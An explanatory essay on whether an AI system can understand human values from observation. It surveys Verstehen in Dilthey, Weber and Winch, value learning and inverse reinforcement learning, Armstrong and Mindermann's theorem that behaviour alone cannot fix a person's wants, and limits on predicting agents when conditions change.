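# Whether an artificial mind can understand human values from the outside

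## What it means to understand people from the outside

Philosophers of mind and of the social sciences ask whether an artificial mind can understand human values from the outside, and the question also has practical importance for people who build artificial intelligence. Human beings mostly learn what others care about by living among them, with similar bodies and feelings. An AI system can instead form an outside model, which is based on observations of people and does not require the system to share their point of view. The dispute is over how much of human value such a model can capture.

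An imaginary system has read ten years of one woman's letters and messages and predicts whom she will forgive. It predicts that she will forgive her brother for never repaying a loan but end her friendship with an old friend who told a small lie about her at work. Both predictions are correct, as are most of the others, and the system is more accurate than her own sister. The sister may still object that the system does not understand why forgiving matters to the woman, or why an apology that took the friend no effort did not count.

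### Five abilities under one word

The objection is hard to assess because "understanding" covers at least five abilities. The system can clearly predict behaviour, which is one of them, but it doesn't need a theory of the person to do so. Perhaps the woman's replies grow shorter before she breaks with someone, and the system has learned this pattern without representing her as wanting anything.

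Attributing beliefs and preferences goes further. The system now holds that she believes her brother was desperate, and that she would rather lose the money than lose him. From this it can work out what she would do if she learned that he had gambled the loan away, a situation her letters never mention.

Applying value concepts to new cases is a separate skill. Suppose she stops bringing up the loan. She may have forgiven her brother, forgotten the debt, or decided that he is not worth the anger, and her messages might look the same in each case. Someone who has the concept of forgiveness can distinguish these possibilities, even in circumstances unlike any in the record. Philosophers disagree about whether an observer with no values of its own could do this, especially with words such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate.

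Another kind of understanding is knowing what an experience is like, such as how resentment feels and how it feels when it lifts. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review of what it might mean for an AI system to understand something, cites the philosopher Stephen Turner's example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't had the experience, not that she misunderstands the word.

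Finally, a person can be moved by a value. A swindler may know what forgiveness means to a victim well enough to time a false apology, but have no desire to forgive anyone.

An argument about one of these abilities need not apply to the others. If a machine has no feelings, that is direct evidence against its knowing what resentment is like. It is evidence against the machine's ability to predict resentful people only if nobody can predict them without having felt resentment, and that claim needs its own evidence. Chen and colleagues consider a similar claim, that having loved may be the only way to build an internal model of love. Even then, the understanding would be the model itself, which the experience helped to produce. On this view, a system that could build the same model another way would understand love just as fully. Similarly, a high score on moral questions is evidence that a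 system can apply value concepts, but it leaves open whether the system cares about any of them.

People disagree about what would show that a system has even a single ability. Chen and colleagues compare two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. People who equate understanding with test scores must prefer the table, while those who care about what is inside the program will prefer the formula, which also works for times that the table omits. They then imagine four scientists who ask whether an AI system understands anxiety. One looks at its internal representations, another at its performance, a third at its history of training and interaction, and the fourth at whether it experiences anxiety. Unless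 the scientists first say what they mean by understanding, they will misunderstand one another. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) likewise argue that old disagreements about the nature of language and cognition underlie the dispute over whether such systems have human-like capacities or only do shallow pattern matching.

### Explanation and interpretation in the human sciences

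The sister's complaint predates computers. In nineteenth-century Germany, the historian Johann Gustav Droysen distinguished explanation, the method of the natural sciences, from understanding (*Verstehen*), the method of history. The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) developed this distinction into a theory of the human sciences, by which he meant the humanities and the social sciences.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), Dilthey thought the natural sciences aim at causal explanation by laws, while the human sciences aim to understand how human and historical life fits together. He allowed causal explanation in the human sciences too, and thought that laws might hold for economic growth, for example, but not for human progress as a whole. In 1894 he wrote that we explain with the intellect alone, while "we understand through the cooperation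 of all the powers of the mind". His reason was that almost every state of mind contains some representing, some feeling and some willing. The mental life of a being that only represented the world would be a matter of causes, but people also estimate, through feeling, the value of what they represent. On this view, an observer without feelings would lack the faculty by which the people it observes find things valuable.

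By 1900 Dilthey had revised this picture. He now held that other people are accessible only from the outside, through what they say, make and do, and that the interpreter has to supply the inside. He thought we know ourselves in much the same way, more from our own expressions and from comparison with others than from introspection. So everyone begins with outward signs, as a machine does. According to the summary in *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026), the human interpreter adds a "re-experiencing" of the life behind the signs, against a background of shared history and culture that Dilthey, borrowing from Hegel, called objective spirit. A system that has read a large share of what people have written has some access to that background. It is a separate question whether the system can re-experience anything, or needs to.

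Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, thought that the two methods belong together. Weber (1921), in *Methodological Foundations of Sociology*, defined the discipline as a science that interprets the meaning of social action and thereby explains its course and effects. An English edition of the text, Weber's *Definition of Sociology* (1994), gives the example of a man swinging an axe. We already understand something when we recognise that he is chopping wood, but to explain the chopping we need his motive, which might be to earn a wage, get firewood or work off a fit of rage. If the motive makes sense of the act, the interpretation has what Weber called adequacy on the level of meaning. However convincing, it remains a hypothesis until experience shows that people do tend to act that way. Weber's example is Gresham's law, by which people spend bad money and hoard good.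 The reasoning is clear, and figures on undervalued coins vanishing from circulation confirm it. A regularity that nobody can interpret remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability", however exactly one can measure it. By Weber's standard, the system that predicts forgiveness meets the requirement of fitting experience but still lacks an account of the woman's motives that makes sense of its forecasts.

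Weber thought an interpreter could understand a person without resembling them, and quoted the saying that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". Imagining oneself in the other's place is a great help in checking an interpretation, but it isn't essential. But the further another person's ultimate values are from the interpreter's own, the harder it is to imagine holding them. Sometimes the interpreter can grasp those values only intellectually, and sometimes the interpreter has to accept them as given facts and reason from there, as people without religious feeling may have to do with acts of religious zeal. A machine with no values of its own would face the most extreme form of this difficulty with every human value. On Weber's account, it could still work out much of what people do by taking their values as given.

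Weber's way of explaining irrational conduct closely resembles an approach in AI. To analyse a panic on the stock exchange, he first worked out what traders would have done without the panic, then attributed any departure from that to emotion. This requires knowing what the traders wanted, and a theorem about inferring wants from behaviour shows that they can't be determined from behaviour alone.

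The British philosopher Peter Winch took a harder line in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). He argued that a student of society, unlike a physicist, cannot decide alone which events are of the same kind, because the people being studied already have rules for what counts as voting, praying or paying a debt. An observer who does not know the rules sees someone put a marked slip of paper in a box, but does not recognize it as a vote. Scholars may add technical concepts, but these have to connect with concepts that the participants use. Winch's 1964 sequel applied the idea to witchcraft. Lagerspetz and Ahlskog, in *Sixty-Five Years of an Idea*, take its lesson to be that belief in witchcraft is not a primitive substitute for science, and that an inquirer should start from how the believers understand themselves. Winch's larger theory has had a mixed reception. Pettit (2000), in *Winch's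 double-edged idea of a social science*, found the claims about understanding individuals persuasive, but judged that none of the claims about society was well established and only some were sound.

Winch also objected to Weber's use of statistics. He argued that the remedy for a wrong interpretation is a better interpretation. Someone could know how probable every Chinese word is and still not understand Chinese, or even realise that it is a language. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant, is in nearly the same position, yet it answers questions in Chinese. Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023), in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, explain this without attributing a mind to the system. Much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use, so a system that models those patterns picks up much of the meaning, but not all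 of it, because people use language in more than writing. This weakens Winch's example somewhat, because although word frequencies would not teach anyone Chinese, the patterns in a vast body of text reflect some of the rules he had in mind.

Anthropologists learn foreign practices, so his point about rules does not permanently exclude outsiders either. But they learn largely by taking part, and their hosts correct their mistakes. An artificial system gets some of that correction if it talks with people, but none if it only reads.

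### Why value learning makes the question practical

Builders of AI systems have to give them something to aim at, which can be described as a policy or a reward function. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. For the woman in the example, it would list whether she forgives each wrong after each sort of apology. A reward function describes the wants behind that conduct. It gives each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it, perhaps a high number for peace with her brother and a slightly negative one for the lost money.

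Hand-written reward functions for human values tend to go wrong, and values differ between cultures and periods, as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) points out. The alternative is value learning, in which an AI system learns what people value from data, such as examples of good conduct. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it only for learning how well decisions accord with values, and uses "value inference" for finding out which values matter in a society, how its members rank them and which ranking could represent them all. It reports that working implementations of value learning in the narrow sense are still scarce.

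Systems usually learn less than the name suggests. Rewards inferred from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A system might therefore give a high reward to dropping the matter of the loan without having any representation of forgiveness. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. They rely on "preferences" instead, which risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices. Much of the field has thus worked on attributing preferences, and systems would have to acquire the ability to apply value concepts as a by-product. Winch gives a reason to doubt that they will, because a record of which option people picked may not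 show what they understood themselves to be doing.

Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, apply Weber's ideas to the design of software that helps people follow long arguments among Wikipedia editors. In two studies of experienced editors, they found that readers draw on six types of information, some of which lie outside the discussion, such as how the community applies a rule in practice and the participants' history and standing. When an editor cites a rule, the system may need an objective description of it, each member's own reading of it, and the reading the group eventually settled on. Cho and colleagues say nobody can know for certain whether supplying all this would make a system understand well enough, so their design leaves the final interpretation to people. They warn that a system that doesn't understand well enough can erase minority opinions and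 make a group believe in an agreement it never reached.

### Three answers

Three general answers are possible, and a person may give different ones for different abilities. For example, someone could consistently think that data are enough for prediction but that no amount of data conveys what grief is like.

The strong thesis is that an outsider can never understand human values, however much it observes. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) comes close to this thesis, drawing on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, for whom meaning depends on a shared practice. In that practice, speakers commit themselves to what they say, others challenge them, and they bear the consequences if they cannot answer. On this account, a language model produces sentences without taking on commitments, so whether its output counts as correct depends on human assessment, however capable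 the model is. Because the criterion is the model's position in the practice rather than its ability, behavioural evidence cannot refute the argument, but the argument also gives no reason to expect the model to get anyone's values wrong. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required position, so the paper does not fully endorse the strong thesis.

The moderate thesis is that an outsider can understand human values if it has something that observation does not supply. Proposals include an assumption about which actions express a want and which are mistakes, a mind similar enough to the other person's to serve as a model of it, and the participant's perspective, from which a person sees some things as worth doing and others as wrong, shameful or funny. The Wikipedia studies support this thesis less than they first seem to, because the local customs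 and old quarrels missing from any one discussion are data that someone could collect. The thesis requires something that would still be missing after that data was collected.

Those who deny both theses hold that a system with enough data can understand human values from the outside. John Wentworth, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), asked whether a powerful enough system that learns from raw data would "learn human values", and what that would even mean. Wentworth put the chance that AI developed along current lines ends up aligned by default at about 10%, but that estimate covers the whole path to a well-behaved system, not just understanding. Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), went further, citing GPT-4, a language model of that year. Its answers to ethical questions were generally reasonable, and Barnett took this as a sign that systems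 were on course to tell good outcomes from bad about as well as people do. Barnett also cautioned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism about advanced AI, had not claimed that AI systems would fail to understand human values, which is a separate issue from whether they would care about them.

People disagree over such claims partly because they use "human values" to mean different things. Some mean what people say and choose when asked. Others mean what people would endorse after much longer and better reflection than anyone has yet managed. GPT-4's answers are good evidence about values in the first sense. There is no record of values in the second sense to learn from, so a system would have to extrapolate, as a person would.

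## Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Weber could separate emotion from calculation in a stock-exchange panic because he assumed that traders want money. An observer who has only a record of the trades has to infer what the traders want and what mistakes they made at the same time, and any one trade could be evidence of either.

Machine learning researchers call this kind of task inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000. Economists were already inferring preferences from sequences of choices, under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, shows that they arrived at similar mathematics independently.

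### From choices to rewards

The method starts with a record of the situations a person was in, the options they had and the ones they chose. The researcher then assumes a behavioural model, a rule connecting what someone wants with what they do. The rule gives the probability of the recorded choices under any candidate reward function. An algorithm searches for a reward function that makes those choices likely.

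A common rule assumes that people take better options more often, but not always:

P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(a′))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over all available options a′. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what they want more. If β is zero, they choose at random, and when β is large, they almost always take the best option. For choices with lasting consequences, researchers replace R(a) with a total that also includes expected later rewards, usually discounted.

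Inferring preferences from behaviour works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16–24%. An earlier model of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a sample set aside for testing.

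A system can imitate an agent well even if it has inferred the wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the inferred preferences only have to produce good imitation if that is the goal, but have to be true if the goal is to know the agent's motives.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose that the woman whose letters the imaginary system read takes tea rather than coffee on 73% of mornings. When we divide the probability of tea by the probability of coffee, the sums cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

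ln(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β × (R(tea) − R(coffee)).

The left side is ln(0.73 / 0.27), which is about 1. From her record we can infer only that β times the reward gap is about 1. She may have β = 1 and a gap of 1 in favour of tea. She may have β = 2 and a gap of 0.5, in which case she cares less about the difference but chooses more carefully. Or she may have β = −1 and a gap of −1, in which case she wants coffee but usually chooses against her preference. In all three cases she would take tea on 73% of mornings, so a longer record would not show which is true.

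Confusing β = 1 with β = 2 does little harm if the system only has to serve her a drink, because she prefers tea either way. The mistake matters more if the system has to weigh how much she likes tea against its price. Confusing β = 1 with β = −1 would make the system serve her the wrong drink, because it would get her preference backwards.

Almost anyone would reject the idea that a person who keeps ordering tea really prefers coffee, and they would be right to. But they reject it because they believe people usually order the drink they want, and that belief doesn't come from the record of orders. Applied to smoking, the same belief would mislead them about a smoker who wants to quit but lights up every day. A system that assumes a positive β everywhere, meaning that people are always more likely to choose what they prefer, will conclude that the smoker wants to smoke. This rule allows for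 random slips, which tend to average out over a long record, but it treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

Even with β settled, it is unclear whether the woman wanted the coffee she chose on the other 27% of mornings. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the noisy-choice rule by assuming that each option's reward includes a part that the chooser knows and the observer does not. On that interpretation, the woman preferred coffee on those mornings, perhaps because she had slept badly. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, an approach from 2007, treats such choices as errors. Both interpretations give the same formula for a single choice. A helper that always poured tea would be right every morning if the coffees were errors, but wrong on 27% of mornings if she preferred coffee.

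Researchers have tried to make the behavioural models more realistic. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk, and Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence against both assumptions. They also report a 2021 experimental study in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate models reduced them. However, they think some error will always remain, because a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science. Another difficulty is that people change. The woman may have drunk coffee for years only because she had never had good tea. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier methods for modelling human error assume a policy that stays fixed over time.

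### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot learn the behavioural model from the same data as the wants without further assumptions. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the person's wants into actions, and includes their biases and mistakes. Putting the reward function into the planner yields the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer has to work backwards from the policy to the pair.

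Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming the observer knows the woman's policy and environment perfectly. Such an observer already knows what she would do in every situation, including ones she will never meet. If the observer still can't tell what she wants, watching her for longer won't help.

Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. The woman's forgiving her brother is therefore compatible with her wanting peace with him, wanting to ruin him, or wanting only something unrelated, such as a lighthouse. A planner that ignores what she wants is absurd, but rejecting it for that reason requires an assumption about planners. Her reward function is not identifiable,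 meaning that no amount of data on her behaviour can determine it uniquely.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all of them by the same positive number, does not change the person's order of preference. The other arises when two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in one environment but not in another, and observers can resolve it by watching the person in more environments. Watching more environments does not resolve the ambiguity between wants and planners, because the policy already covers every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be without an added premise.

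They also work out what the ignorance could cost. Suppose that a machine acts on the woman's behalf. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have earned for her with the best policy and the reward that its actual policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017): whatever policy π the machine follows, there is a reward function R for which

Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function).

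Suppose a machine serves the woman one cup of either tea or coffee, and the reward for each drink lies between −1 and 1. If the machine always serves tea, its regret could be as high as 2, the maximum, which happens when tea is worth −1 to her and coffee is worth 1. If it tosses a coin to choose, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy has a better worst case. Watching her does not lower this bound, because every reward function is compatible with what she does. The bound describes only the worst case, however, and gives no reason to expect that a real machine would do so badly.

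*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar result for archives of a person's life. If two possible people would leave statistically identical archives but prefer different actions, a procedure that works only from the archive gives the same mixture of answers for both. Its chances of being right about each person therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time for at least one of them. Another ten years of letters would not change this. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to exclude one of the two people could change it, so the paper does not conclude that learning someone's preferences is impossible.

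### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method fails to rule out absurd explanations of a person's behaviour, even though some, such as a planner that ignores its owner's wants, look contrived. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. By this measure, some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

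They construct three "degenerate" pairs directly from the policy:

- **(p_π, 0):** The woman wants nothing at all, and her planner simply carries out the policy.
- **(p_g, R_π):** Her planner takes whatever gives the highest immediate reward, and her reward function gives 1 to the action that the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else. She forgives her brother because forgiving him is what she does.
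- **(−p_g, −R_π):** Her reward function gives −1 to the action that the policy prescribes, and her planner always takes the action with the lowest reward. She dislikes everything she does and does it for that reason.

If a pair fits, running its planner on its reward function produces the policy. So no fitting pair, including the sensible one, can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair needs only the program for the policy and a few extra lines. This proves that the degenerate pairs are at most a small constant more complex than the simplest possible explanation.

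Another pair, (−p, −R), reverses the values that the sensible pair (p, R) assigns to the woman. The planner −p flips the sign of every reward before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). When its reward function is −R, the two minus signs cancel, and −p(−R) = p(R) = π. This woman wants the opposite of everything the real one wants, but she always acts against her own wants and so behaves identically. Since the new pair adds only two minus signs, a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The coffee lover with β = −1 is a small example of the same reversal.

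Armstrong and Mindermann proved outright that any reward function fits any policy, and that the degenerate and reversed pairs produce the right behaviour, but whether those pairs count as simple depends on the programming language. One could invent a language that encodes the sensible pair as a single 0 and needs enormous programs for everything else. They therefore limit their claim of simplicity to "reasonable" languages, where short programs can perform operations such as inserting two minus signs or applying a planner to a reward function. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, but there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language.

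Their further claim, that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, is a conjecture. One argument for it is that a sensible pair has to match human judgements about which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for goods. The pair would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that judgements of rationality vary. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, people in one culture disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of the questions can change what someone reports about their own values. A sensible pair would therefore contain information about whoever is judging as well as about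 the woman. A third argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple rule that extracts wants from behaviour, and have not found one.

These arguments show that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the alternatives. Human behaviour comes from a complicated brain, so the shortest program that reproduces it must also be long. Perhaps that program uses something like wants and a planner, in which case the sensible pair would be about as simple as any other. Even then, it could not be much simpler than the degenerate pairs or its own opposite, and which of them was simplest might depend on details of the programming language.

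Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the woman who wants nothing, since her planner runs as fast as the policy does. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function does not exclude her either, and limiting only the complexity of the planner does not exclude the woman who wants to do whatever she does. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider this an ad hoc fix and expect that someone could build new degenerate pairs that divide the complexity in any proportion.

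A similar uncertainty arises in physics, where it hardly matters. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but an engineer would get the same results with either. Two accounts of a person's wants can also predict exactly the same behaviour, but a machine that tries to satisfy those wants will act very differently depending on which account it uses.

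A comment on the essay suggests one account of a coffee drinker, that she would rather drink less but can't wake up otherwise. Another account, built on the same pattern, is that people want heroin and avoid it by mistake, since those who try it go on to behave as if they wanted it. With suitable assumptions about human error, both accounts can fit everything people do. A machine would help the woman cut down if it acted on the first account, but would supply people with heroin if it acted on the second.

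"Understanding" a person can mean predicting what they do or knowing what they want, and the theorem shows that an observer could do the first perfectly without the second. Armstrong makes a related distinction in *preferences as an instinctive stance*, in response to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict it, and good predictions are enough to justify doing so. But someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences needs a different justification for attributing them, because many sets of preferences predict the person's behaviour equally well.

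### Alice's poker hand

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic case than planners that reverse every want. Alice is playing poker against Bob. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice can call, which means matching his bet so that both show their cards, or she can fold and give up the pot. Either choice ends the hand.

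Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. Perhaps she wants money, has worked out the odds from the cards, and expects to win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, so she calls because his confidence has convinced her that he has the winning hand. She is rational in both cases, but in this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. Her call rules out some combinations of belief and desire, such as wanting money and expecting to lose, but the call alone doesn't reveal what she believes or what she wants.

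The obvious objection is that we can also observe Alice outside this hand. We could see how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. An Alice who wants money would soon behave differently from one who wants Bob.

Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, but argues that it works only because we already assume a great deal about human beings. We assume, for example, that people who want someone's affection tend to respond to flirting, and that people are more candid with close friends than with opponents at cards. Without such assumptions, Alice could want Bob and yet behave in every situation exactly as she would if she wanted money. She would rebuff him, tell her friends that she finds him dull, and take his chips whenever she could. Such an Alice doesn't match anyone's idea of a human being, but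 her behaviour can't show that she doesn't want Bob.

A sceptic might think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because both sides expect an ordinary observer to find out what Alice wants.

In practice, observers can often work out what a person wants, and Armstrong himself calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He disputes where the observer's knowledge comes from. People often agree that someone is angry, or that drink has clouded someone's judgement, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

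Neither the woman's sister nor the system, then, reads wants directly off behaviour. Any advantage she has comes from the assumptions she brings. Armstrong proposed extracting such assumptions from people and giving them to machines. A critic replied in the comments that the assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, though he did not think either task was insoluble. The theorem shows only that a machine needs such assumptions, not how it might acquire them.

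### What economists can identify

Economists usually make a strong assumption about the planner: people maximise their expected reward, apart from influences that the observer cannot see. This excludes the Alice who wants Bob and rebuffs him, but it leaves three unknowns: the person's rewards, their beliefs about what each action leads to, and how heavily they discount the future. Rawat and Rust explain that choices alone do not determine all three. With ten situations and two options in each, knowing exactly how often someone takes each option gives ten independent numbers, but there are twenty rewards to determine, as well as the beliefs and the discounting.

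Part of the difficulty is that a reward can move along a chain of events without changing what anyone does. Imagine a student who attends dull lectures. He may enjoy them, or he may dislike them and want the degree at the end. In general, if r(s, a) is the true reward for action a in situation s, one can choose any function h of the situation and define

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × E[h(s′)] − h(s),

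where s′ is the situation that follows, E is the expected value and δ is the discount factor. The student with reward function r_h behaves exactly like the student with r, as long as actions keep the same consequences. If the university starts awarding degrees without attendance, the two students part ways. The student who enjoys lectures still goes, and the other stays at home.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the researcher sets the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. These rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly, whatever the true rewards are. Like the degenerate pair in which the woman wants to do whatever she does, they are an unreliable guide to what someone would do if circumstances changed.

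Economists add assumptions to infer rewards from behaviour. They often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which is called rational expectations. If they also know the discount factor and the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation, they can calculate all the other rewards. For instance, a study of people who read serialised fiction set the reward for giving up the story at zero. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly.

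Knowing what people want can also help us infer what they believe. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game. With some further restrictions, they could then infer what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve. If they had been unsure whether the players wanted to win, they would have faced the same problem as someone watching Alice.

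Experiments also help. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that observers can identify an agent's rewards up to a constant if they see it act in two environments where its actions have sufficiently different consequences. Watching the student before and after the change in attendance rules is an informal example. The proof assumes a particular form of noisy choice. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's result still holds, because a student with reversed wants and a reversed planner would behave like the original in both environments.

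Some questions can be answered without knowing exactly what a person's rewards are, because every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. Governments can use such predictions. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past data provide little evidence of what a tax cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred drivers' preferences from how they bought and sold cars under the existing tax. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The revenue and emissions forecasts are about behaviour, so later behaviour could show them to be wrong. The claim that most citizens would be better off also depends on treating their purchases as evidence of what they want, which is doubtful for a driver who regrets buying a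 large car.

### Predicting people when conditions change

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed an observer who knows the whole policy, but a real observer sees only some situations and has to extrapolate to the rest. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far such extrapolation can go. They were interested in people predicting AI systems, but their mathematics covers any agent that acts on a causal model of the world, so it can also describe a machine predicting a person. They generously assume that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the conditions where the observer has watched it.

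In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, for patients whose blood pressure also affects their recovery. Some patients then start taking another drug that keeps their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers construct two causal models that the AI might hold, both consistent with everything the observer has seen. In one, B now works for 80% of patients and A for 20%; in the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. The models agree about patients who had that blood pressure naturally, but disagree about how the others would fare if a drug gave it to them. So an observer who knows that the AI wants its patients to recover still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

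Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can rule out a decision under a change of this kind. The condition is easier to satisfy if the new circumstances were already common in the data. An observer who knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, cannot rule out any decision, however much past behaviour is available. Observing the agent in several environments or knowing which causes affect which outcomes narrows the possibilities. They widen again if the agent's beliefs are only approximately right, or if its real goal differs somewhat from the one the observer has measured.

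This limits the system that predicts whom the woman will forgive, and it limits her sister in the same way. The system's success over ten years of letters is good evidence that it can predict similar quarrels. If the woman inherits a fortune or joins a strict religious order, its forecasts depend on the beliefs about money or sin that it attributes to her, and the letters may be consistent with several such beliefs.

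Bellot and colleagues also asked whether behaviour reveals if an agent means to be fair. Under the definition they use, an agent intends to be fair to someone if it believes the person's outcome would have been the same had they belonged to a different group, such as the other sex. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with a perfectly fair intention, and that no behaviour can show that an agent is even close to fair in this sense. Behaviour does limit what an agent can believe about harm. If two treatments each cure 90% of patients, for example, the agent cannot believe that choosing one deprives more than 10% of patients of a recovery they would have had with the other.

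## What must be added to the data, and where it can come from

People routinely work out what others want, even though behaviour alone is consistent with any set of wants. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. People do not learn these assumptions from observation, on this account, but bring them to it.

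Probability theory shows where the beliefs enter. To judge how well a reward function R explains a policy π, an observer has to add up all the planners p that might connect the two:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The term P(π | R, p) is easy to calculate, because a given planner either turns R into π or does not. But P(p), the probability of each planner before anyone has acted, has to come from a source other than the observed behavior. An observer who considers a planner and its reverse equally likely, and has no prior view of what people want, will never be able to tell a person's values from their opposite.

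The theorem rules out only a machine that starts with no view about planners and arrives at one by watching. It doesn't restrict who can hold such a view or how they get it, so it doesn't show that only a fellow human being can understand people. People may have inherited their view, or may get it by using their own minds as a model of other people's, but a programmer can give a machine one by entering a probability distribution. The moderate thesis is therefore right that observation needs a supplement. The remaining questions are which supplements work and whether anyone can supply them accurately enough.

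### Writing people's mistakes into the model

One method is to describe a human weakness mathematically and add it to the system's possible explanations for behavior. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for temptation. In its example, a walker takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the shop is closer to where she started, so her route looks inefficient whether she wanted doughnuts or vegetables.

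Their explanation uses hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward after a delay of d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Suppose the café is worth 24 to the walker and a doughnut is worth 12, with k = 1 and delays in minutes. When she sets out, the café is seven minutes away and counts for 24/8 = 3. The nearer doughnut shop is four minutes away and counts for 12/5 = 2.4, and the one on her path to the café is five minutes away and counts for 12/6 = 2, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the shop on her path, the doughnut counts for its full 12 and the café, still two minutes away, counts for only 24/3 = 8, so she goes into the shop. Evans and colleagues also modelled a walker who foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid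 the shop.

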